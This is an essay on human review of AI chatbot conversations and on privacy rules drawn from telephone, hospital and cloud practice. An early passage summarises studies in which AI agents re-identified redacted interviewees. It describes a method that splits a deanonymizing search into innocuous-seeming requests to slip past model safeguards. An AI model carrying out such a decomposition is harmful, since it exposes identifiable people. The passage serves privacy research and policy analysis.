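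The 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025 are a closer match to rated chats. An AI tool had asked scientists, creative professionals and other workers how they use AI, and Anthropic had redacted some details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) showed that an AI agent could easily recover at least some of the redacted information. Lermen and colleagues then tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their agent proposed names for 11, and the researchers judged nine to be correct, although they couldn't fully verify the matches.

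Across the whole set, the success rate is much lower, at under 5% in two papers. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied Li's method to all 1,250 interviews and found verifiable evidence in 53 that identified the person or a small group they belonged to. *AgentDoxx* (2026) at first linked 61 interviews to a named individual, then repeated the searches to check the matches. *AgentDoxx* also describes an indirect method that never states identification as the goal. The user asks the AI what kinds of public work people in the interviewee's profession produce, then which details in the interview describe such work, and finally asks it to search the web for matching works. Each request looks harmless, so a model's safeguards may not stop it.

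This method works best on people who have published something. A midwife with no public work would be harder to find on the web, but a rater who knows her could easily recognise her. For other raters, much depends on whether they can copy text out of the rating tool. A rater who can only look at the screen has to remember or retype the facts, while one who can copy whole chats could run a search on each of them for a few dollars.

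Companies could obscure facts as well as names, for example by changing "midwife" to "health worker". *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* tests this kind of rewriting on its 53 interviews, measuring how many people an agent can still identify and how much useful content survives. The same trade-off affects rating, because a rater who sees only "health worker" may not be able to tell whether an answer about a midwife's night shifts was right.

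### Learning from chats that nobody reads

For some purposes, companies don't need raters. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system for finding out what people use Claude for without having employees read their conversations. A Claude model, instructed to leave out private details, writes a short description of each chat. Software groups similar descriptions, and Claude gives each group a title and a summary. Clio discards groups that come from too few users, and Claude also checks for any remaining private details. An employee might learn that many people ask for help with cover letters, but not what any of them wrote.

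Anthropic tested Clio on invented chats whose subjects it already knew, and the system recovered the mix of subjects with about 94% accuracy. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. A person reading the chats one at a time might well have missed the network, because the abuse was visible in the pattern across accounts but not necessarily in any single chat.

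Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. OpenAI took a similar approach in a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, in which software classified the messages and the researchers did not read them. Clio's protection depends on a model omitting private details when instructed to, which models don't always do. Google researchers addressed this weakness in 2025 with Urania, a system that uses differential privacy, a mathematical technique that adds random noise to strictly limit how much any one user's data can affect the results.

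A company can learn from summaries of this kind that thousands of people ask about medication, but not whether the answers were correct, kind or dangerously vague, which raters can judge. Companies increasingly use AI models to judge answers too, but somebody still has to check that the models' judgments match those of people. For example, a model that flatters users too much may fail to detect flattery in another model's answers. Companies could do more of this checking with invented chats or with volunteers who have agreed to it, but they would miss some of what ordinary users do.

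### What companies have to tell users

European law already covers whether users should know that outsiders will receive their data. In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB*, a case that arose from the failure of a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked the bank's shareholders and creditors for comments. It passed some of these to the consulting firm Deloitte, replacing each name with a code that only the SRB could match to a person. Some shareholders and creditors complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

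The SRB argued that the comments were anonymous to Deloitte, but the court held that this didn't settle whether the SRB had to inform people. As Constantin explains, the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, before it passes anything on, and depends on whether that organisation can identify them. Because OpenAI knows whose account a chat came from, Constantin concludes that it had to inform users when it collected their chats, whether or not a contractor could work out who wrote them.

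This reading is reasonable, but OpenAI could still dispute it. The case arose under the data protection rules for EU bodies, which closely resemble the rules for companies but are a separate law. The rules for companies also let them name categories of recipients instead of each supplier, and OpenAI's help page mentions "service providers". The dispute would then be about whether an ordinary user can understand from those words that a stranger may read their chat, and whether a help page is prominent enough. The court also accepted that coded data may not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. That could help suppliers, but the re-identification studies make it harder for them to claim they have no such means.

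In the United States, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in September 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that OpenAI misled people about how private their chats are, because "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. A judge must give approval before the two can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

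The complaint's figure of millions is an allegation, though a few hundred full-time raters could plausibly read that many. Whether users consented may be harder to settle. OpenAI can point to its help page and to the setting that lets users opt out of model improvement. The plaintiffs can answer that people can't meaningfully agree to something they have never heard of, and that the setting is on by default. The press does not appear to have reported any ruling in the case by early December 2026.

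## Telephone companies: limits on listening to customers

Early telephone operators connected calls by hand and could listen to any of them. Machines connect calls now, but a phone company's engineers can still listen in because repairing the lines requires access to them. Lawmakers accepted that carriers (companies that transmit other people's communications) can listen, and limited the reasons their staff may do so. AI companies' privacy policies also list reasons for opening chats, but each company writes its own list and can change it.

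### The American rule on calls

Under US federal law, a person who intercepts someone else's call or electronic message can go to prison for up to five years. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) makes an exception for the staff and agents of communications providers. They may intercept, disclose or use a message in the normal course of their work if this is "a necessary incident" to providing the service or to protecting the provider's rights or property. The exception covers an engineer who hears part of a call while tracing a noise on the line, but not one who keeps listening because the conversation is interesting. It also covers an investigator checking whether a customer is cheating the billing system.

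The same provision bars a company that offers telephone service to the public from using "service observing or random monitoring except for mechanical or service quality control checks". The company can sample calls to check that the service works, but not to learn what its customers talk about.

The ban on random monitoring applies only to "wire" services, a legal term for those that carry the human voice. In 1994 Congress extended the staff exception to electronic messages such as email, a change that the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions* calls a "technical correction". Congress did not extend the ban, so the exception covers an email provider's staff without that limit.

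### Customer records and German secrecy

A separate American law, section 222 of the Communications Act, protects records such as whom a customer called and what they paid. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates carriers, and its *In the Matter of AT&T Services, Inc* (2015) explains that a carrier may use these records, disclose them or let anyone see them only to provide its service or something necessary to it, unless the customer agrees or the law requires otherwise. The FCC also requires carriers to take reasonable measures to "discover and protect against" unauthorised access. Its definition of a breach includes "exceeding authorization", so an employee with a valid password can commit one.

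German telecommunications secrecy covers what people say on a call and the circumstances of the call, including whether someone took part in it. Providers may learn only what they need to run the service and protect their systems. Under section 206 of the German Criminal Code, an employee who reveals such facts without authorisation faces up to five years in prison or a fine. A technician who tells a friend that two neighbours phone each other every night could commit this crime without listening to their calls. In the United States, section 222 of the Communications Act applies to carriers, not their individual workers, but a 2006 law makes it a crime to sell phone records without permission.

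### Call-centre workers at AT&T

In 2013 anyone who had an AT&T customer's name and the last four digits of their Social Security number could ask the company online to unlock a phone for use on other networks. Three workers at a supplier's call centre in Mexico used their logins to collect these details. Over 168 days they opened 68,701 accounts without authorisation, and the details of 51,422 customers were used in 290,803 unlock requests. At least two workers confessed to selling information to a buyer they knew as "El Pelon". Workers in Colombia and the Philippines opened about 211,000 more accounts, bringing the total to almost 280,000.

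The three workers in Mexico each opened an average of 136 accounts a day for this scheme, counting weekends, so a simple daily count might have exposed them. There were also earlier warnings. In December 2012 an AT&T employee suspected a worker at the same call centre of passing on customer information, and the centre fired that worker for opening accounts without leaving notes. A second worker came under suspicion a month later and resigned. AT&T didn't report either incident as a breach until September 2014.

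The company's systems also showed workers more information than they needed. Billing details appeared on the same page as the information for unlocking phones, although AT&T found no evidence that anyone misused the billing details. In Bogotá, three managers whose logins were used in the scheme could see full Social Security numbers until AT&T masked the numbers in May 2014.

AT&T did not contest, for the purposes of the settlement, that it had broken the rules. It agreed to pay $25 million, less than two hours of its 2013 revenue. It also agreed to restrict access to customer data, watch for suspicious account activity, monitor its suppliers and train staff every year. A compliance officer had to certify to the FCC, under penalty of perjury, that AT&T was doing so. Most of these duties expired after three years and the rest after seven.

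In December 2014, before the settlement, AT&T stopped asking for information from customer records when someone wanted to unlock a phone. That change probably did the most to stop the scheme, because this buyer no longer had a reason to pay call-centre workers, even though they could still open customer accounts.

Other criminals pay carrier staff to transfer phone numbers. If an employee moves a customer's number to a new SIM card, whoever holds the card receives the customer's texts, including login codes from banks. In March 2024 Jonathan Katz, a former manager at a phone shop in New Jersey, pleaded guilty to taking part in such a scheme in 2021. According to federal prosecutors, Katz received $1,000 in bitcoin for each number moved and a share of the profits. Customers whose numbers are moved lose their signal and soon know something is wrong, but they notice nothing when an employee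 only reads their records, just as users notice nothing when an AI company's employee reads their chats.

### The FCC's power to fine carriers

In 2024 the FCC fined T-Mobile roughly $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million over their handling of customers' location data. The carriers had sold this data through intermediaries. One of the companies that obtained it, Securus, let police officers locate phones if they uploaded a warrant or similar authorisation. The FCC found that a Missouri sheriff had obtained phone locations by uploading irrelevant documents, including an insurance policy, which evidently nobody read.

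AT&T and Verizon paid their penalties and then argued in court that the Constitution entitled them to a jury. Appeals courts disagreed until June 4, 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one for the FCC in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026). The FCC won because the court held that FCC orders don't oblige anyone to pay. To collect a penalty from an unwilling carrier, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the case again, before a jury if the carrier wants one. Meanwhile, the carrier owes no interest, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid order against it.

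The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more companies may now refuse to pay, although lawsuits are expensive and hurt a company's reputation. The FCC may also find it harder to get settlements like AT&T's in 2015, because carriers can refuse more confidently.

### Whether these rules reach a chatbot

Wiretap law is easiest to apply when a company carries a call between two people. A ChatGPT user is writing to a program that OpenAI runs, so OpenAI can argue that it is a party to the conversation and intercepts nothing. Federal law lets a party record a communication unless the purpose of recording is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. It also forbids providers from divulging messages in transit, except those addressed to the provider itself.

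Timing also helps OpenAI, because courts have generally held that interception has to happen while a message is travelling, and raters read stored copies. The Stored Communications Act protects stored messages from intruders but exempts access that the provider authorises. On this view, a chat is a message to the company, and an employee may read it as a shop assistant may open a customer's letter to the shop.

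The main reply is that users don't think they are writing to OpenAI's staff. They use a chatbot much as they would use a private notebook or a phone line. The U.S. Congress had some sympathy for this kind of argument when it extended wiretap law to email. *Senate Report 99-541* (1986) noted that email providers often kept copies of private correspondence for about three months, and that the user's privacy interest "should not change" as a result. But the senators were thinking of letters between people, which a company only carried. Their reasoning supports passing a new law for chatbots better than it supports extending the old one to cover them. German secrecy law has a similar limit. It protects communication between people, so it probably doesn't cover one person writing to a machine.

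Users' expectations have not persuaded every court. In February 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that conversations with a chatbot lack the legal protection of conversations with a lawyer, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Rules AI Chatbot Conversations Can Be Seized as Evidence* (2026). The ruling concerned evidence in fraud cases, not wiretapping.

California's wiretap law is stricter than the federal one because it generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to recording. Several recent cases concern AI companies whose software listens to other people's conversations. In August 2025, Judge Susan Illston let a claim proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant had taken a customer's call to Domino's Pizza. Judges have used two tests in such cases. The "extension" test treats the AI company as the restaurant's tool, like a tape recorder, unless the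 company actually uses the recording for itself. Illston chose the stricter "capability" test, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). Under that test, an AI company can count as an eavesdropper if it is able to use calls for its own purposes, such as improving its product.

A federal court in Illinois was more lenient in January 2026 towards RingCentral, whose AI analysed calls to the dental company Heartland. Inside Class Actions reports that the court dismissed a patient's lawsuit because the analysis fell within the ordinary course of RingCentral's business, and held that refining the AI with call data was "at minimum incidental" to the service. The patient has since filed an amended complaint alleging that RingCentral also trains its own models on the calls, according to JD Supra's *When AI Answers the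 Phone* (2026).

In August 2026 another California judge, Eumi Lee, let wiretap claims proceed against Otter.ai, which transcribes online meetings. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* explains that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them to develop its own models. In these early rulings, both California judges decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim.

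ConverseNow, RingCentral and Otter all stood between people and whoever they were talking to, whereas in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation the user is talking to OpenAI. The California rulings would fit better if a clinic ran its patient chat on OpenAI's or Anthropic's model. The patient would be writing to the clinic, and the AI company could be the eavesdropper if it were free to use the messages for its own purposes. A contract that forbids training on the messages would then protect the AI company as well as the patient.

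At least two pending cases involve ChatGPT. In the proposed class action that Law360 reported in September, two users object to outside contractors reviewing chats without consent. Amargo Couture's suit, filed in May 2026, alleges that tracking code in ChatGPT passed users' prompts to Meta and Google, in breach of federal and California wiretap law, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026). OpenAI replied that Couture had consented by accepting its terms and privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). The judge tentatively scheduled a hearing for November 2, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

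The consent defence depends on whether users had a fair chance to see the terms. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that a California judge found in August that Grok's sign-up and chat screens don't give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms. The dispute was over a clause on where users may sue, but the finding could also weaken a claim that users agreed to let people read their chats.

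Plaintiffs also struggle to find out what happened to their data. In July a judge dismissed a suit over Gemini's alleged tracking of users' email and chats, partly because the plaintiffs couldn't specify what Google had accessed, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*. The judge allowed them to try again. Users who suspect that an employee has read their chats would face the same difficulty, since only the company has the records.

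### Rating as a quality check

Even if wiretap law doesn't apply to chatbots, its list of permitted reasons can serve as a standard for judging what AI companies do.

| Reason for which phone company staff may listen or disclose | Closest practice at an AI company | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a fault | An engineer opens a chat to find out why the app failed | Well |
| Protecting the company from fraud | An investigator reads chats from an account that is attacking the system | Well |
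| Telling police about a message found inadvertently that seems to concern a crime | A safety reviewer reads a chat about planned violence | Poorly, since classifiers search for such chats on purpose |
| Checking service quality | A rater scores answers in a sample of ordinary chats | In part |

Like a telephone quality check, rating uses ordinary conversations, chosen to show the company how well its service works. The comparison holds even when outside contractors do the rating, because the American exception covers a provider's agents as well as its employees.

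A phone company sells a connection, so someone checking it can listen for noise or a dropped line and ignore what the callers are saying. OpenAI sells answers, and a rater can't judge an answer about a miscarriage without reading the question. If "service quality" includes the quality of the answer, the exception for checking it permits reading any chat. Raters may also see a summary of the user's earlier conversations, as if a phone engineer testing one call had notes on the customer's previous ones. The company may also train later models on the results, whereas testing a phone line doesn't require keeping anything from the call.

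A law that copied the telephone rule for chatbots would therefore probably permit projects like OpenAI's. But it would make reading a chat out of curiosity a crime for individual employees, not only a breach of company policy. The rule on customer records would restrict rating more. A carrier may use those records only for the customer's service or something necessary to it. OpenAI can answer a user's question without training its next model on it, so under a similar rule it would need the user's agreement before doing that training.

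## Hospitals: recording who opened each file

Unlike a telephone engineer, who can usually mend a line without knowing whose it is, a doctor in an emergency department may need an unconscious stranger's medical record within minutes. If the system blocks access because nobody has assigned the patient to that doctor yet, the patient may get a drug they are allergic to. Hospitals therefore tend to let many staff open many files, record every opening, and punish anyone who looked without a good reason.

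Letting staff open files and recording who did makes sense when wrongly refusing someone access could be fatal. But the hospital can punish misuse only after someone has read the file, and only if it finds out.

### What American hospitals have to do

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US law on medical privacy, covers hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. It generally doesn't cover what people tell a chatbot through a personal account, even if they paste in their test results.

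HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to limit staff to the information they need for a task. The hospital has to work out which groups of staff need which kinds of information. For example, a billing clerk may need the date of an operation but not a psychiatrist's notes. The rule is much looser for treatment. It doesn't apply when one doctor asks another for a record to treat someone, and a hospital may decide that the doctors and nurses treating a patient need the whole file.

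HIPAA's access control rules require a hospital's systems to admit only people who have been given access rights. Every user needs their own login, and the hospital needs a procedure for reaching records in an emergency. The audit control rule requires the hospital to be able to "record and examine" activity in systems that hold electronic records. Other provisions require it to review its logs regularly and to discipline staff who break its rules, but HIPAA doesn't specify how much of the log anyone has to read.

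The access and audit rules are part of HIPAA's Security Rule, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed to revise in January 2025 but has not finished revising. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) explains that HHS had planned to act by May 2026 but now calls the revision a "long-term action". In November, the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) still treated it as a proposal. According to the law firm Clark Hill, the changes would include requiring multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and expanding encryption. These would mostly help against hackers, because a nurse looking up a neighbour already has a valid login and the system decrypts the file for anyone who logs in.

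HHS did finish revising HIPAA's separate Privacy Rule, which contains the minimum necessary limit. Alder (2026), in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*, reports that the final rule came out in November 2026, almost six years after the proposal, and is meant to support care coordination and strengthen patients' rights to their information. The proposal included a new exception to the limit for coordinating an individual patient's care, so the limit may become looser for that work.

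### Breaking the glass

Many hospitals normally limit who can open a file but let staff override the limits in an emergency. They call this "breaking the glass", after fire alarms that anyone can set off, though not without being noticed.

The Dutch data protection regulator described one such system in detail when it investigated the Haga Hospital in The Hague. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toegang tot digitale patiëntdossiers door medewerkers van het HagaZiekenhuis* (2019), staff could normally open the files of patients who appeared on their own department's clinic schedule, worklist or bed list. The hospital closed off psychiatry, psychology, sexology and medical social work files from everyone else. An employee who needed more went through these steps:

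1. The employee searched for a patient who wasn't on the department's lists, or opened part of a file belonging to a specialty they had no rights to.
2. A warning appeared, telling them that they weren't authorised to see this information.
3. The system asked why they needed it anyway.
4. Once they had given a reason, they could open the file. They didn't have to wait for a colleague's approval.
5. The log recorded who had opened which patient's file and when, as it did for every other opening.
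6. Under the hospital's policy, somebody was supposed to check later whether the access had been legitimate.

After the warning, an employee can't easily claim they opened the file by accident. The stated reason also gives a reviewer something to check. If a doctor writes that a ward called them about a patient's chest pain, the ward should have a record of the call. But without the last step, an employee can type any reason.

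### The celebrity's file in The Hague

In January 2018, employees of the Haga hospital looked up the file of a well-known Dutch person who was a patient there. The hospital's own inquiry found that 197 employees had opened the file, 100 of them improperly, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' decision to fine the hospital, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019). Haga later revised the 100 to 85. The hospital had looked into this file because so many people had opened it, and one employee reading an ex-partner's file would not have stood out in this way.

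Haga rarely checked its log, though the regulator found no fault with the log itself or with the hospital's rules on who could see what. Its policy was to check one randomly chosen file every two months, and in 2017 it had about 28,500 admissions and 158,000 first outpatient visits. From January to October 2018 it checked the celebrity's file and six others that patients or employees had asked about, and found nothing wrong with the six. It had no software to pick out unusual patterns.

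Haga replied that checking a file took a lot of work because staff had to go through the log line by line and decide whether each person belonged to the patient's care team. The hospital estimated that the first three of five steps took about eight hours, which was a third to a half of the whole job. A full check would take 16 to 24 hours. At that rate, checking one file for each admission in 2017 would occupy roughly 270 to 400 full-time employees, assuming each works 1,700 hours a year.

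The regulator also objected that employees could log in with just a username and password. This weakens the log as evidence, because it records only which account opened a file, and someone else could have been using that account.

The fine was €460,000. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, threatened a further €100,000 for every two weeks that the problems continued past the start of October 2019, up to €300,000. A court cut the fine to €350,000 in 2021, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Haga Hospital*. Haga had by then promised to review all break-the-glass openings every week. The regulator accepted this as a systematic check but said the hospital also had to look for misuse of files that staff could open without breaking the glass.

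The Amsterdam hospital OLVG had the same problem as Haga. The same regulator fined it €440,000, partly for failing to check properly who had opened which records (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines OLVG hospital for inadequate protection of medical records*, 2021). Patients can also sue. *Ziekenhuis aansprakelijk voor schade door onrechtmatige inzage medewerkster in patiëntendossier* (Oostveen and Rijsenbrij, 2023) discusses a 2022 judgment that made a hospital pay damages because an employee had snooped in a patient's file and the hospital hadn't checked its logs adequately.

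### The security guards in Yakima

At Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State, 23 security guards in the emergency department used their logins to open 419 people's records without a work reason. They could see names, addresses, insurance details and some notes about treatment, according to HHS's *Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington settles breach that affected 419 people* (2023). That is about 18 patients per guard, so this was probably not a one-time incident.

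The hospital reported the breach in February 2018 and settled more than five years later. It paid $240,000, or about $570 per patient, and accepted two years of monitoring. It didn't admit liability in its settlement agreement with HHS, but it promised to analyse its security risks and rewrite its policies.

This case should have been easier to prevent than Haga's. Guards don't treat patients, so the argument for wide access in emergencies doesn't apply to them. If the hospital had followed least privilege, the guards couldn't have opened the treatment notes, and the hospital wouldn't have needed a log to catch them.

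### What one email did

The best evidence that checking logs changes behaviour comes from a trial at a large academic medical centre. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 medical staff whom the centre's monitoring system flagged between January and July 2018. All had, without permission, opened the record of a patient they weren't treating. The centre emailed 219 of them the same night, saying they had opened a record "without a known work-related purpose" and that this violated the patient's privacy. It sent nothing to the other 225.

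Four of the employees who got the email (2%) improperly opened a record again by the end of July, compared with 90 of those who weren't sent it (40%). The unwarned group did so another 326 times, and in 313 of those cases they went back to the same patient's record, so most of these employees seem to have been interested in one person. The centre's rules forbid staff to look up relatives, friends and coworkers without written permission, which suggests that some of the patients were people the employees knew.

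The paper's title calls the trial nonrandomized, but the text says the centre chose the people to warn at random. The methods section describes a statistical test on hospitals' Medicaid costs, apparently left over from a different paper. One author worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records. Still, a gap between 2% and 40% in groups of this size is far too large to be due to chance, and sending a same-day email costs almost nothing.

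Some of the warned employees may have decided that snooping was wrong, while others may have learned only that the hospital was watching. A few may have asked a colleague to look instead, which the trial could have missed. The trial also measured only repeat offences, so it can't show how many people would never have looked if they had expected an email. The centre postponed all discipline until the trial was over, so the email worked without any punishment at the time.

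The email could go only to people the system had flagged. Later checks confirmed that every file opening in the study was a real breach, but Jiang and colleagues don't report how many improper openings the system missed.

### Nine true alerts and a thousand false ones

Finding misuse in a log is hard because nearly all openings are legitimate. Suppose staff at a group of hospitals open a million files a day, and ten of those openings are improper. A program that catches 90% of the improper openings and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the proper ones would flag nine improper openings and about 1,000 proper ones each day.

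The program catches nine of the ten snoopers. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 innocent openings, or about 1,000, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per alert, the hospitals need about 168 hours of checking a day, the work of 21 people. Nearly everyone the reviewers question will have done nothing wrong, and the reviewers may start to dismiss alerts out of habit, including the real ones.

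For half of the alerts to be real, the program's false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 111,000. Catching the tenth snooper as well would barely change the number of false alarms.

Hospitals can get around part of this problem because they know, at least roughly, who is treating whom. Suppose that appointment lists, ward lists and referrals explain 99% of the openings. That leaves 10,000 a day in which the employee has no known link to the patient. Suppose also that nine of the ten improper openings are among them. Running the same program on this smaller pile gives a very different result:

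| | All openings | Openings with no known link to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Openings a day | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Improper openings | 10 | 9 |
| True alerts | 9 | about 8 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | under 1% | about 45% |

The drawback is that the hospitals stop looking for one snooper in ten, such as a nurse who reads too much about a neighbour who is a patient on her own ward. The Dutch regulator told Haga that the hospital couldn't ignore this kind of misuse.

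The table is also somewhat optimistic, because openings without a known link are more unusual than average and the program would probably raise more false alarms among them. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, there would be about 100 false alerts for eight real ones. The lists of who is treating whom also have gaps, because doctors cover for each other at night and specialists give informal opinions. Haga's staff spent hours reconstructing care teams by hand. Even so, the link between clinician and patient is a hospital's most useful tool for finding snoopers.

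### What an AI company could test against

People at OpenAI and Anthropic have no relationship with users like the one between doctor and patient. A rater normally has no earlier connection to the user whose chat they open, and any such connection is a reason for suspicion. An engineer tracing a fault might need a chat from any user, and a researcher inspecting training data may go through thousands of chats in an afternoon. A program that flagged access without a known relationship would therefore flag nearly all of it.

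The company could instead check each opening against a task. A support worker should have a request from the user, a safety reviewer a flag from a classifier, and a rater an assignment. If the software blocks any opening without one of these, or marks it as an exception, the company has something close to a hospital's ward list. This check would work worst for engineers and researchers, whose tasks are often too vague to show which chats they need.

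It would also help to record whether the employee or the software chose the chat. An employee can look up an ex-partner by searching for a name or email address, but not by working through a queue that software has filled. Such searches should be rare at a company where most reading comes from queues, so reviewers could check all of them. This check would work better at AI companies than at hospitals, which have to allow searches by name all day. It wouldn't catch a rater who photographs chats from the queue.

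AI companies need wide access much less than hospitals do. A fault that affects millions of users, or a chat that suggests someone is about to kill people, may justify opening a file immediately, but rating answers and handling most support requests can wait a day. A support worker can also usually ask the user for permission, which a doctor can't do with an unconscious patient. An AI company that copied hospitals' wide access along with their logs would be accepting, mostly for convenience, a risk that hospitals take to save lives.

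Breaking the glass would suit the exceptions well. An engineer who needed a chat outside their normal work would see a warning, give a reason and get access at once, and somebody outside the team would check the reason within a few days. The company could also send the same-day email from the trial whenever someone opened a chat that matched no task. But the staff at that medical centre were nearly all curious about someone they could name, and an email may not deter an employee who copies chats to sell.

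OpenAI and Anthropic already say that they log staff access to at least some user content. Haga logged everything too, so it is more useful to ask an AI company how many log entries it checks and how it picks them.

### Letting the user see the log

Patients in the Netherlands can ask their hospital or other care provider who has viewed their file, according to a minister's answer to parliament published by Officiële Bekendmakingen. Under HIPAA, Americans can ask only for a list of certain disclosures of their records, which leaves out disclosures for treatment and billing and doesn't show which of the hospital's own employees looked.

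A patient can spot things in a log that software would miss. If a nurse in another department opens the file, software may treat it as an ordinary consultation, but the patient may recognise the nurse as her former husband's new girlfriend. A chatbot user is much less likely to know anyone at the company, so the names wouldn't help most users. But if the log gave a date and a reason, users would still know that a safety reviewer or a rater, for example, had read their chat on 3 March, and could complain if the reason made no sense.

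A company has good reasons to leave the names out. Safety reviewers read messages from people who threaten violence, and some of those people would be angry about losing their accounts. The company might also have to delay telling a user while the police investigate.

European law already comes close to this compromise. In *Pankki S* (2023), a bank customer in Finland wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The EU Court of Justice held that people are entitled to know when and why staff consulted their data, but not normally the names of employees who were following the employer's instructions, unless the person asking needs the names to enforce their rights. The ruling interprets the EU's general data protection law, which also applies to AI companies with users in Europe. A European ChatGPT user could therefore ask OpenAI for the dates and purposes of any staff access to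 their chats. OpenAI might answer that it can't trace chats it separated from the user's account before raters saw them.

AI companies don't seem to routinely tell users which staff have read their chats. Christakis found that users typically can't learn whether a company has picked their chat for review, so they presumably can't see who read it either. A company could put a log of staff access in the account settings, next to the list of devices that have logged in.

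## Cloud providers: approving access case by case, or making it impossible

Cloud companies store customers' files and run their programs, but their staff rarely need to read either. A hospital has to let doctors open a stranger's file quickly, whereas a cloud engineer can usually repair a mail server without reading anyone's mail. Some providers therefore require staff to ask the customer each time before looking at their data. A few have built servers that their own staff can't see into.

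### Ring's open archive

Ring sells video doorbells and indoor cameras, which people put in nurseries and bedrooms. In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Ring over who could watch the recordings. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), Ring gave every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, full access to every customer's videos until September 2017. A support agent helping one customer could watch the videos of thousands of other customers, and an engineer working on an outdoor floodlight camera could watch recordings from customers' bedrooms. Ring stored the videos unencrypted, and until July 2017 nothing stopped staff from downloading them.

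Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, picking out cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". He often spent an hour or more a day on this, and the company's systems never detected it. A colleague noticed and told her supervisor, who replied that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor escalated the report only after seeing that the man watched only "pretty girls".

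Ring then made support agents get the customer's consent, but it left hundreds of other people with standing access. In January 2018 another employee used a female colleague's email address to find her camera and watched her recordings. In May an employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about the customer's videos. The FTC says Ring learned of these cases only through reports, and that Ring does not know how many others there were because it had no basic monitoring before February 2019.

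Ring's handbook prohibited misuse of data, and employees signed an agreement to the same effect. AI companies' policies on reading chats may be better written, but a policy alone would not have stopped the Ring employee who watched customers through their bedroom cameras.

Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It agreed to pay $5.8 million, according to the National Law Review, and to run a privacy programme for 20 years. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) allows staff to watch a private recording only to comply with the law, investigate suspected illegal activity, defend Ring's legal rights, prevent harm or financial loss, or do something the user has expressly agreed to. Ring has to log each time someone opens a recording and check each year whether everyone with access still needs it. It also had to delete the older recordings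 that staff had annotated for research and, where technically feasible, any models or algorithms it had developed from them.

The order has no general exception for improving the product. Ring needs the user's express consent for that, and accepting the terms of use doesn't count as consent. The six AI companies that King and colleagues studied appear to train on chats by default, so an order like Ring's would require them to ask users before letting raters read their chats.

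Another clause gives companies a reason to make content unreadable. It exempts Ring from logging or monitoring staff who can access only encrypted recordings and can't decrypt them.

### One support request at Microsoft

Microsoft sells business customers a form of just-in-time access called Customer Lockbox, in which the customer has the last word. Google Cloud offers a similar service called Access Approval. Suppose that a lawyer's mailbox stops working and the law firm asks Microsoft for help. According to Microsoft, the request then goes through these steps:

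1. A support engineer tries the usual diagnostic tools, which show how the service is running, and concludes that they need to see the firm's content.
2. The engineer files a request with the firm's name, the ticket number, the service involved, and when and for how long they need access.
3. A Microsoft manager approves or refuses it.
4. Lockbox emails the person whom the firm has chosen as its approver. The email contains no sign-in link, presumably so that customers don't get used to clicking on links that a fraudster could imitate.
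5. The approver signs in separately and decides. If they refuse, or don't answer within 12 hours, the engineer gets nothing.
6. After approval, the engineer can work for the time requested, up to four hours, using commands that Microsoft has approved in advance. The access then ends automatically.
7. The firm can search a log of its own decision and of what the engineer did. The log calls the engineer "Microsoft Operator", so the firm learns what happened without learning a name.

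Customers without Customer Lockbox still get some protection. Microsoft says that none of its staff have standing access to customers' content in these services, and that a second employee must approve any request for access.

Customers can veto support engineers' access only if they have one of Microsoft's top-tier business plans or buy the veto as an extra. It covers business users' conversations with Microsoft 365 Copilot. An individual who uses Copilot through a personal account has no one to approve or refuse such access, and a veto over support engineers would not restrict the contractors who rate people's photos.

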